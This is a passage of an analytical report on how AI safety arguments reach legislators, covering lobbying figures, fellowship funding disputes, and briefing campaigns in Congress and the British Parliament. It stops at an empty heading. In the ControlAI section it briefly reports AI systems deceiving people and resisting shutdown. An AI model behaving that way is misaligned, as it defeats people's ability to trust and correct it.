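> Senator, the big AI companies are trying to build systems that beat people at almost any mental task. Some researchers think they could do it within a few years. Developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line, so they can't fully explain why a system does what it does. One research group, MIRI, warns that we could lose control of something that powerful, with catastrophic results. It wants companies to test for dangerous abilities and the government to keep a register of the most advanced chips. You could support the register now. It would also help with chip smuggling, which you've already spoken about. The industry will probably say the register will put us behind China.

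At a hearing, the senator might turn this into a single question for an AI executive:

> Can you promise this committee that your company will never lose control of its AI?

The memo keeps most of what matters, but the corridor version and the question lose a lot more.

| What goes missing | Where | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, the Hinton interview and the design business | Memo | Harmless |
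| Most of the reasons to expect that AI's goals will conflict with ours | Memo | Changes the meaning: the reader has to trust MIRI instead of judging its argument |
| Minor requests, such as money for research on tests | Corridor | Harmless |
| The agreement not to build such systems | Corridor | Changes the meaning: the chip register looks like MIRI's main request |
| The reassurance about today's systems | Corridor | Changes the meaning: the senator may think the warning is about ChatGPT |
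| Extinction as the most likely outcome | Corridor | Changes the meaning: "could" and "catastrophic" would also describe a large cyberattack |
| The danger from every developer | Question | Changes the meaning: the subject is now one company's diligence |

Another serious and easily missed loss is the condition attached to a claim. Bourgon makes his strongest claims only about what happens if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment. In that case, he says, loss of control "will result" and extinction is the "most likely outcome". About systems in the near future, he says only that there is a "significant chance" of an existential threat. Suppose a senator thought there was a 30% chance that companies would build such an AI too early, and an 80% chance of extinction if they did. The overall risk would then be 24% (0.3 × 0.8), but an aide who left out the condition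 would report 80%.

The hearing question is also poor because the executive can answer that the company takes safety extremely seriously, and nobody will have learned anything. A better question would be, "What test result would make you stop training a model, and who outside your company would see it?" This contains even less of MIRI's reasoning, but a vague answer would be informative. Ruben Gallego's question to Marius Hobbhahn in September was also short and got a specific answer.

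### Caplan's two communities

In 1979 the social psychologist Nathan Caplan argued that officials make so little use of research because they and researchers live in separate communities, with different languages, values and rewards. A researcher's colleagues respect careful qualifications, while an aide's boss may want to know by noon whether to co-sponsor a bill. Caplan's theory accounts well for the problems with length, vocabulary and citations.

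It explains other parts of the case less well. Blumenthal had Altman's warning in plain English and still took it to be about jobs. Bourgon writes about licensing, liability and the Commerce Department's budget, so he has learned much of the other community's language. And Christiano and Naam disagree with each other even though both are on the experts' side.

Later research also casts doubt on such a sharp division. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, which draws on a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews with public servants, concludes that the idea of two communities may be "misleading and flawed" because some officials value and use academic research much more than others. Australian public servants have different jobs from congressional aides, but members of Congress also vary, from the physicist Bill Foster to colleagues who have never used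 AI. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls the two communities a metaphor, and it is probably less useful for predicting how a particular official will treat research.

### Haas and the advantages of a close-knit group

Haas wanted to know why experts sometimes get their way. He studied what he called epistemic communities, networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject. Their members share four things:

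- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for deciding which claims are valid
- a policy project that they want to advance

Officials turn to groups of experts when they don't understand a problem well enough to know what they want, often after a crisis. The experts can then define the problem and rule out some options before anyone votes.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposes that the more cohesive a group of experts is, the more influence it will probably have. She thinks that relationships within the group matter even more than shared valid expertise, and that officials often see experts who speak with one voice as more legitimate. If she is right, the friendships, jobs and donors that connect the AI safety network should make it more persuasive in Washington, which would count against the claim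 that insularity weakens its arguments. But Cross offers this as a hypothesis to test, and she discusses critics who think scholars have exaggerated such groups' influence.

The network fits Haas's description only in part. It judges claims by its own standards, for example through comments and promotions on the Alignment Forum. Haas expects such standards to be internal and doubts that outsiders could evaluate them, so the shortage of journal articles doesn't necessarily disqualify the network. But its members don't share a single policy project, since some build advanced AI and others want to stop it. This division may matter less than it seems, because *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) found that the American experts who shaped nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals.

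Recognised expertise is a bigger problem. The scientists who worked to protect the ozone layer, one of Haas's cases, based their authority on atmospheric science, an established discipline. AI safety was much newer, and six leading members of the House Science Committee openly questioned its research in a letter sent on 14 December 2023, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). Another part of Congress had asked the network for advice, but 15 days after the date on Bourgon's statement, these members doubted whether its findings deserved public money.

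Haas's view and the complaint about insularity can both be right, because experts can be close-knit and still open to criticism. Close relationships help them agree on a message and repeat it, and outside criticism gives officials a reason to believe it. The ozone scientists could have both, but the AI safety network has had much more closeness than outside criticism.

Finding out whether expert unity or peer review matters more would require varying them separately. A researcher could send each aide one of four versions of a memo about AI chips. The versions would cite either a forum post or a peer-reviewed article, and describe the experts as either united or divided. If unity did more to make aides pass the memo on, that would support Cross, while if peer review did more, the complaint about insularity would look stronger. Getting enough aides to take part would be difficult. If 138 replied,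 as in the 2023 survey of senior staff, there would be about 35 replies for each version.

Haas and his colleagues instead compared officials' beliefs over time, and compared countries where an expert group was active with countries where it wasn't. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 offers a chance for a similar comparison. Haas would expect confused officials to turn to the network after a shock like this, whether or not its work had appeared in journals. Hawley's subcommittee called two people from the network as witnesses. This is only weak evidence for Haas's view, because a chairman picks witnesses for many reasons and senators can listen to an expert without changing their minds.

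Cross's review of the research suggests that experts do better when their goals are compatible with those of existing institutions. Bourgon's request for more export enforcement money meets that condition, unlike the request for a worldwide halt, so it should make progress sooner however united the experts are. Congress did later raise the budget of BIS, as this predicts, but its members' worries about China explain the increase at least as well as anything MIRI wrote.

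### Are the arguments simpler than experts think?

Some people in the network think their colleagues exaggerate how hard the risk is to explain. They have explained it to taxi drivers, academics in other fields and strangers at parties, and found that most quickly understand that something much smarter than people can outwit them and cause trouble. In their view, talk of inferential distance is partly vanity, and it has given researchers an excuse not to approach outsiders who would have helped them.

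Much of this is true. The basic worry rests on far fewer than seven premises, and a senator can ask who is responsible for a model without understanding how it is trained. Yudkowsky himself warns that an audience will find a speaker condescending if he hints that he is a dozen steps ahead of them.

The usual reply is that the simple version works only until someone raises an objection. A listener may say that software can't affect the physical world, that such systems are a century away, or that engineers will surely fix the problem first. Each objection needs its own answer, and some of the answers involve unfamiliar steps. Quick agreement is also weak evidence of understanding, because plenty of people agree just as quickly that aliens visit the Earth, and a taxi driver who nods along may just be polite.

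A person who accepts only half of the argument can also draw the opposite conclusion. It is easier to believe that advanced AI will be extremely powerful than that its makers won't control it. Someone who believes only the first claim may decide that the United States should build it before China does, and vote to speed up the work that Bourgon wanted to stop.

How much an official needs to understand therefore depends on the request. A senator can support a chip register after hearing a one-minute version of the argument, because the register would help against smuggling even if MIRI is wrong about everything else. An international ban on smarter-than-human AI would be expensive, and its opponents would attack every premise of the argument for it for years. A senator who supported the ban would need to understand why the third and fifth premises might be true and be able to explain them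 without an aide's help.

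## Who brings AI expertise to Congress, and who pays for it?

Few senators have an aide who could explain the premises of expert arguments about AI, so their offices get a lot of help from people paid by outside organisations. These include company lobbyists, think tank researchers and congressional fellows. Fellows are specialists who join an office for a fixed term, usually at an outside organisation's expense. An aide with 10 hours a month for AI will find it hard to turn down free help from someone who works on it full time.

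### Lobbying as free labour

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued that lobbying is a subsidy to members who already want the same thing as the lobbyist. In their theory, lobbyists give these members information, political intelligence (such as how colleagues plan to vote) and staff work, and mostly don't try to change politicians' minds or buy their votes with campaign money.

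The theory explains some puzzling facts. Lobbyists spend most of their time with members who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their goal were persuasion. Campaign contributions looked far too small to buy votes; one study of farm bills put the price of a vote at about $180 in extra contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Members also readily meet with think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to offer.

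Hall and Deardorff start from members' shortage of time. A member cares about several subjects and has to work to make progress on any of them, while a lobbyist concentrates on a few. In their model, the member divides a fixed amount of effort between the lobbyist's subject and everything else. The lobbyist increases the total effort available to the member without changing the member's preferences.

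Suppose a lobbyist saves an aide eight hours by writing a speech on AI that the member was going to give anyway. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, most of those hours will go to other subjects. The typical aide from the earlier estimate, who spends an eighth of 80 hours every four weeks on AI, would spend one more hour on it. An aide whose boss cares about AI, and who spends a quarter of 100 hours on it, would spend two more. The lobbyist therefore gets twice as much extra time spent on AI by helping the more committed member.

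Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, because an office has to put in its own time to use the help. If an aide spends 10 hours on AI and a lobbyist matches each hour, the office gets 20 hours of work. Since each hour the aide spends on AI now produces more, the member might increase the aide's time on it to 15 hours.

| | Hours of work on AI | Hours of work on other subjects |
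| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical aide, no help | 10 | 70 |
| Typical aide, given eight hours | 11 | 77 |
| Aide whose boss cares, no help | 25 | 75 |
| Aide whose boss cares, given eight hours | 27 | 81 |
| Typical aide, matched hour for hour, who moves five hours to AI | 30 | 65 |

For AI, the theory predicts that Nvidia's lobbyists will mostly help members who already favour selling chips abroad, and AI safety groups will mostly help members already worried. It also predicts that both will favour committee chairs, who can get more done with the same help, and won't spend much time on opponents or on the 150 or so members with no substantial public statements on AI. The theory implies that even a group like MIRI, which can't help anyone get re-elected, will get meetings with members who share its aims.

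Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but think the conditions for this are fairly uncommon. AI may be an exception, since many members had no settled view of it when the lobbyists arrived.

The theory can sound reassuring because nobody sells a vote. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes a summary of law professor Lawrence Lessig's darker version, in which members come to Washington caring about several issues, find free help for only some of them, and drift towards those. For example, a member who wanted to act on both data centres and biased hiring software might find ten people offering to help with the first and nobody with the second.

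### Company lobbyists

Companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. The latest quarterly figures below, for 2026, come from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) for Meta; *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) for Google's parent company, Alphabet; and *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) for the other three. The 2025 totals come from Transformer and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic's 2025 total was calculated from its combined total with OpenAI.

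| Company | Whole of 2025 | Latest quarter in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $26 million | $5.9 million (July to September) |
| Google | $16.5 million | $4.13 million (January to March) |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $2.15 million (July to September) |
| Anthropic | about $3 million | $2.11 million (July to September) |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | $1.53 million (July to September) |

AI companies' lobbying spending is growing much faster than that of the older tech giants. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its spending that summer at $50,000 or more. Its quarterly spending has since grown roughly fortyfold, while Meta's has risen from $5.1 million to $5.9 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $5.75 million in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Their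 total through the third quarter was about $9.4 million, more than the $6 million they spent in all of 2025.

The exact amounts are uncertain. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 61% from a year earlier, but the table's figures total only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, and gives Nvidia's 2025 spending as $6 million where the table has $4.9 million. The totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on. Nvidia's filing includes 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

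Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for these five companies and Microsoft in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) lists 307 in the previous quarter, including 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. The other 130 or so worked for Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Issue One, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

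Many other industries lobby on AI too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of those registered, worked on AI issues in 2025. That count includes anyone who mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres in even one filing, so many of these lobbyists presumably know little about the technology. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

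The companies disagree about regulation. In Illinois, Munis reports, OpenAI backed a bill to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability even if their systems caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would make developers publish safety plans and would set up an incident-reporting system. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but this appears to conflict with Anthropic's position in Illinois.

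Campaign money is separate from lobbying, and the sums are much larger. By April 2026 major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PACs, groups that can spend without limit on elections. By comparison, Munis reports that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying over three months. Hall and Deardorff based their subsidy theory partly on contributions of under $1,000. The theory doesn't cover members who fear a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, who could easily change their votes without changing their minds.

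### Think tanks and training for staff

Think tanks supply the reports, witnesses and draft proposals that congressional aides don't have time to produce. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for a large share of their early work on AI. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. These figures come from Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

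That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed several policy groups a detailed plan to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was not final and that its own rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations. Even if both organizations are right, funding would still influence which subjects had a finished plan ready when an aide asked for one.

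The Foundation for American Innovation teaches AI policy to mid-career staff from Congress and the administration through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior people in government, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who directs its AI policy work, told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in general, "but especially on the right".

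This kind of training gives an office knowledge but no additional staff. The office loses that knowledge when the trained person leaves, although a Republican aide who moves to the administration brings it there. The San Francisco trips are useful for seeing new systems, but companies with a stake in the rules host them.

### What a fellow does

Kiri Wagstaff worked on machine learning and Mars rovers for nearly 20 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona on AI from 2023 to 2024. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had recruited her for a special group of six AI fellows. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) says she interviewed on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August.

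She analysed AI bills, met companies and constituents, and trained Kelly's staff to use AI. She also listed ideas for new laws, and Kelly told her which he preferred. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Commerce Department run a national campaign to teach people what AI can and can't do. Kelly and a Republican, Mike Rounds, introduced it in July 2024. Its supporters had to start again in the next Congress, when they combined it with another education bill.

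Wagstaff's work fits the subsidy theory well. Kelly chose the goal, and the fellowship supplied months of work that his office probably couldn't spare. But she had left by the time the bill came back in May 2025.

Demand for fellows is much higher than supply. Wagstaff says the AAAS had 36 congressional fellows, covering every scientific subject, for about 90 openings. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which specialises in AI and biosecurity, has placed more than 50 fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Fellows are far fewer than the 324 lobbyists, but they work in the office all day, whereas a lobbyist may get only half an hour with an aide.

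### The Horizon dispute

In autumn 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, which it had "effectively created" the year before. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the defence, homeland security and state departments.

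According to Politico, the arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

The main complaint was that the network misdirected lawmakers' attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said its focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and worried that it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would act on AI once and then stop paying attention. If he was right, passing a law about extinction could keep Congress from passing one about discrimination.

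Critics also suspected that AI companies would benefit. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. One of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and another was married to the company's president. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, so it would protect them from competitors.

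Tim Stretton of POGO, the watchdog group that now tracks AI companies' lobbying, said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a specific policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only looked independent.

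Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and didn't steer fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its money Open Philanthropy still provided. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. The offices that commented said either that senators made their own decisions and senior staff supervised the fellows, or that their fellow did little AI work.

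An August 2022 document from Open Philanthropy complicates the claim about screening. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. A description like that can attract mostly people who already share the employer's views, even if the employer honestly doesn't test for them.

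Some effective altruists thought the article unfair, but a few conceded that it was reasonable to raise the conflicts of interest. One guessed that ordinary corporate lobbying would look no better under the same scrutiny. That may well be true, though companies at least have to report their lobbying every quarter. The full disclosure Skaggs requested would take very little effort and address much of the criticism.

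The fear about attention looks weaker after three years. Congress passed no AI regulation in 2023 or 2024, by Wagstaff's account. The first notable law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, banned people from publishing intimate images of others without consent, including computer-generated ones, which is the kind of present harm Raji wanted Congress to address. The defence bill for 2026 also created a steering committee on the future of AI, so Congress evidently had time for both. None of this shows what Congress would have done without the fellows, and it still hasn't passed a law on most of the harms Raji listed.

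The argument about profits has become harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models would burden the big companies most, because smaller ones don't build such models. According to PYMNTS, the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. This is only one case, but it shows that government control over releases can hurt a company the critics expected it to help.

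Horizon has grown. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends giving to Horizon, says every fellow who finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge spoke to several fellows and others in Washington, but it doesn't examine the charge that the programme gives one set of AI risks priority over others.

Transformer notes that critics still complain about technology fellowships' links to the industry. Kevin Kosar thinks such fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Zwetsloot similarly said in 2023 that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

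### The rival advisers of 2024

By 2024 a competing group was advising lawmakers. Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The group told lawmakers that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

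In 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on the most advanced models. He told Politico that maybe people should be scared, but that before legislating "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

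The evidence that the companies changed both men's minds is thin. Obernolte had signed the December 2023 letter questioning the quality of AI safety research, so he was sceptical at least four months before that interview. IBM's help to him looks more like support for an ally than persuasion. Lieu did change his position, so persuasion fits his case better. But he has a computer science degree, and he may have noticed on his own that nobody had given him a specific harm to write a law against.

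In 2026 Obernolte helped write the draft Great American AI Act, which includes a federal framework for the most advanced models. He evidently now thinks these models need one, and may have thought so all along. Such a framework doesn't have to include licences, so he may still oppose them. The AI-assisted audit of members' statements still lists Lieu among those most concerned about safety, but it is weak evidence of his views in 2026 because it may have relied partly on what he said in 2023. The Hugging Face break-in has since given him at least one concrete harm to consider.

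### Too much research and too little advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks safety funders prepared badly for this contest. In 2025 he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thinks researchers already understand the main problem, which is that a chief executive who releases a dangerous model early collects most of the profit and bears little of the harm. In his view, changing that takes political effort that another paper won't supply.

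He also thinks good enough policies already exist. The simplest would require a company to get a second opinion from an insurer, an auditor or a regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. He estimated that his own, stricter plan would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He put the benefit at $1 trillion by valuing a life at $1 million and assuming a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people. The 0.1% is an assumption, and a research institute could use the same number to justify its own funding.

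The usual argument for waiting is that nobody knows which policies would help. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus even on whether speeding up AI was good or bad, and by 2023 he favoured some policies, but only tentatively. Rules can also go out of date. Green-Lowe's bill covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a threshold that might mean little in a few years. He proposed an office to keep updating it, and he thought a law that worked for three years was still better than none.

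Lieu's question is probably a better argument for research. He wanted to know what harm a law would prevent, and more advocates with the same evidence could not have told him. A ratio of three to one also depends heavily on who counts as an advocate, which is hard to say. Chris Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, for example, could be counted as either researchers or advocates when they testified about the Hugging Face break-in. Green-Lowe also had an interest in the conclusion because he needed donations.

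Still, the subsidy theory supports part of his case. A busy aide needs someone who can draft an amendment within days, and few researchers are free to do that. Paying for more such people would be cheap. One per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. American tax law restricts how charitable foundations can pay for lobbying, however, so the foundation could not simply spend the money that way. And if Hall and Deardorff are right, the new advocates would mostly help members who already worry about AI and have little effect on the others.

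## Does explaining AI to policymakers change what they do?

Explaining AI to policymakers seems to persuade some of them to take small public steps, such as signing a statement, but there is little evidence that it has produced laws. Most of the evidence comes from advocates who tracked what followed their own meetings. Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that advocates will find a few allies through such meetings but change little in most offices. The most detailed account of a briefing campaign in Congress fits that fairly well.

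### About sixty meetings in 2023

In May and June 2023, an advocate who writes as Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. Orpheus was working with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and got the meetings by emailing technology policy aides. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the aides as busy, grateful and much more open-minded than Orpheus had expected. Few had firm views on extinction. The aides asked how a large language model differs from other AI and how many companies build the most advanced systems.

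Many aides seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and didn't expect their bosses to either. They were glad that someone else was thinking about it. About 10% of offices were considering their own AI legislation or a central role in someone else's. Orpheus found about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help advance a bill, roughly one for every 15 meetings.

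Even these modest results may overstate the effect of the meetings. The offices considering legislation had presumably started before Orpheus arrived, and the four allies may have cared already. Orpheus thinks finding those allies was probably the most useful part of the trip. Finding allies is a good reason to hold meetings, but it is different from changing people's minds.

Orpheus also rarely emphasised loss of control, mentioning it as one item in a longer list of dangers, so an aide who agreed that AI could threaten global security may have been thinking of cyberattacks. Many aides asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus didn't have. The written proposal was more than 20 pages long, and halfway through the trip Orpheus started bringing a one-page summary instead.

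### ControlAI in the British Parliament

The campaign group ControlAI has published more numbers, mostly from Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimates that 80 to 85% of the British parliamentarians she briefed between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot for simple jobs such as help with a speech. One in three of those she briefed agreed to back a public statement that cites experts' warnings of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, though staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

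Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers her briefings up to February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Over 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement.

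A third of the first 70 briefings is about 23 supporters, so the campaign gained nearly 80 more during the next 70. That is more than one new supporter per briefing, so some of them must have come by another route, and the total doesn't mean that the success rate rose from one in three to more than two in three. García Martínez says the campaign sped up once it had 40 to 50 supporters, because they introduced her to colleagues and other parliamentarians felt safer joining. Constituents were also using ControlAI's website to email their MPs. Someone who signs because trusted colleagues have signed may understand the argument well, but they didn't sign because of the explanation alone.

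The campaign's other results are also mostly statements rather than action. MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025, and the House of Lords discussed the subject twice in January. That is a lot of attention for an idea that many of the speakers hadn't heard of a year before. She also gives some of the credit to events such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

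### What made the explanations work

García Martínez found that who gave the warning mattered a great deal. When she said that AI poses an extinction risk, parliamentarians were likely to ask how, and she felt that a policy adviser at a campaign group lacked the authority to answer. So she started with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She let people read the names before explaining what worried the signatories.

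The explanation had to be short enough for a parliamentarian to repeat. She summed up how developers train models with the line "AI is grown, not built". Her listeners were very surprised that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must first show that their products are safe. When she brought out newspaper articles on AI risk, people often asked to keep them.

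She learned from objections what her explanations left out. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and bad ones. When a parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, she responded by asking whether boards always prevent harm. Another parliamentarian interrupted her to say they could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". After that, she brought up possible next steps much earlier.

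This sounds sensible but rests on one person's impressions. She could have tested some of it by opening half of the 140 briefings with the list of signatories and the other half with the explanation. If a third of one group and half of the other had signed, the difference would have been just about large enough to be statistically significant.

### How far to trust these results

Neither campaign had a control group, so nobody knows how many of the British supporters would have signed after reading a one-page letter. The people who gave the briefings also reported the results. In both campaigns, they noticed that politicians and their staff are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so they looked for actions such as introductions and signatures. That is a good precaution, but it doesn't show whether the briefings caused those actions.

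The parliamentarians who listened had also chosen to do so. They had answered an email, sometimes after several reminders, and in Britain they typically gave 45 minutes of their time. Those who never replied may well have been less interested or more hostile, and a campaign that reached them would probably succeed with fewer than one in three.

Results from Britain may not apply to the United States. In the British briefings, party seemed to matter less than background, such as having studied computer science or worked on another problem that requires international cooperation. A member of Congress who signs a similar statement has to consider that the president calls the danger a hoax and that the industry may fund an opponent.

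Results from the United States would partly settle whether explaining AI to policymakers changes what they do. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 and helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. These figures measure ControlAI's effort rather than its effect on policymakers. ControlAI counts its supporters in Britain but gives no equivalent American count alongside these figures.

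### The Schumer forums and the boot camps

Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums of 2023 were the most prominent attempt to teach senators about AI. At the first one he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand, including the heads of the biggest technology companies. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left committees to work out most of the rules.

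The House held a similar exercise. Its task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of 2024, and all 24 members endorsed them, according to NOTUS. Few AI bills have become law since. Learning together helped these members agree on a text, but agreeing on 85 recommendations is much easier than choosing one and defending it against the people who would lose money if it passed.

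It is hard to say how much the senators retained. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders complained in April of "no serious discussion" of extinction risk in the Senate. Yet one of Schumer's forums had been about doomsday scenarios. Sanders may not have counted a closed meeting, or it may have left little impression. Schumer himself would have learned almost nothing about AI agents from a briefing in 2023, and by September 2026 he wanted more information. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes his demand that month for a classified briefing for all senators on tests of advanced AI, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

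Since 2022, Stanford University researchers have taught congressional staff from both parties at AI boot camps that last a few days. Nobody seems to have measured whether the participants' offices then did anything differently. Stanford could measure this fairly easily if more aides applied than it could take. It could fill the places by lottery, then compare the bills, letters and hearing questions from the winners' and losers' offices.

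### Experiments on other subjects

Researchers have run this kind of comparison outside AI. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a field experiment with an American state legislature that randomly determined which legislators would get briefings on particular bills. The briefings made legislators more likely to co-sponsor those bills. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he found evidence that legislators also take cues from colleagues who were briefed, which is what García Martínez thinks happened in Britain.

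*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, cared more about studies with large samples, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

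These experiments make it hard to argue that politicians simply ignore information. The information was assigned at random, so the results can't be due to the keenest politicians turning up. But a mayor can send reminder letters without anyone's permission, while a member of Congress who wants to regulate advanced AI needs hundreds of colleagues to agree. The letters are also cheap, and no industry spends millions to stop them. The evidence for them comes from completed trials, whereas the evidence for regulating advanced AI is partly a forecast.

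The results probably carry over best to actions a member can take alone, such as co-sponsoring a bill or writing to a company. If a briefing raised the chance of co-sponsoring an AI bill by 10 percentage points, briefing 100 members of the House would add about 10 co-sponsors. That would help the bill get noticed, but passing it in the House takes 218 votes if every member votes, and a leader willing to schedule the vote.

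### Have officials not heard the case, or not accepted it?

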